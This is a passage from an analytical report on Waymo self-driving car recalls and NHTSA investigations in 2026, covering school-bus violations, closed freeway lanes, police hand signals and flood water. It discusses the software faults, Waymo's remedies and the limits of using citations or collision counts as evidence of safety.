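In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the remedy was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations, since a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited. To judge the remedy, NHTSA also needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

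### Closed lanes, police signals and floods

A wrong priority also contributed to Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the priority, improved recognition and made the cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

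Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall later that month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so the June software would have passed a test that counted only collisions.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The specification probably lacked a requirement that an order to stop stays in force while the officer is out of sight. Like the rule on cut-ins, this requires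 the car to keep track of recent events. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Slowing down was too weak a response, since it doesn't make deep water passable. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo introduced an interim remedy the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Withdrawing from freeways in November was the same kind of measure. It removed the danger at once, but at the end of the month Waymo was still working on software that would let its cars return.
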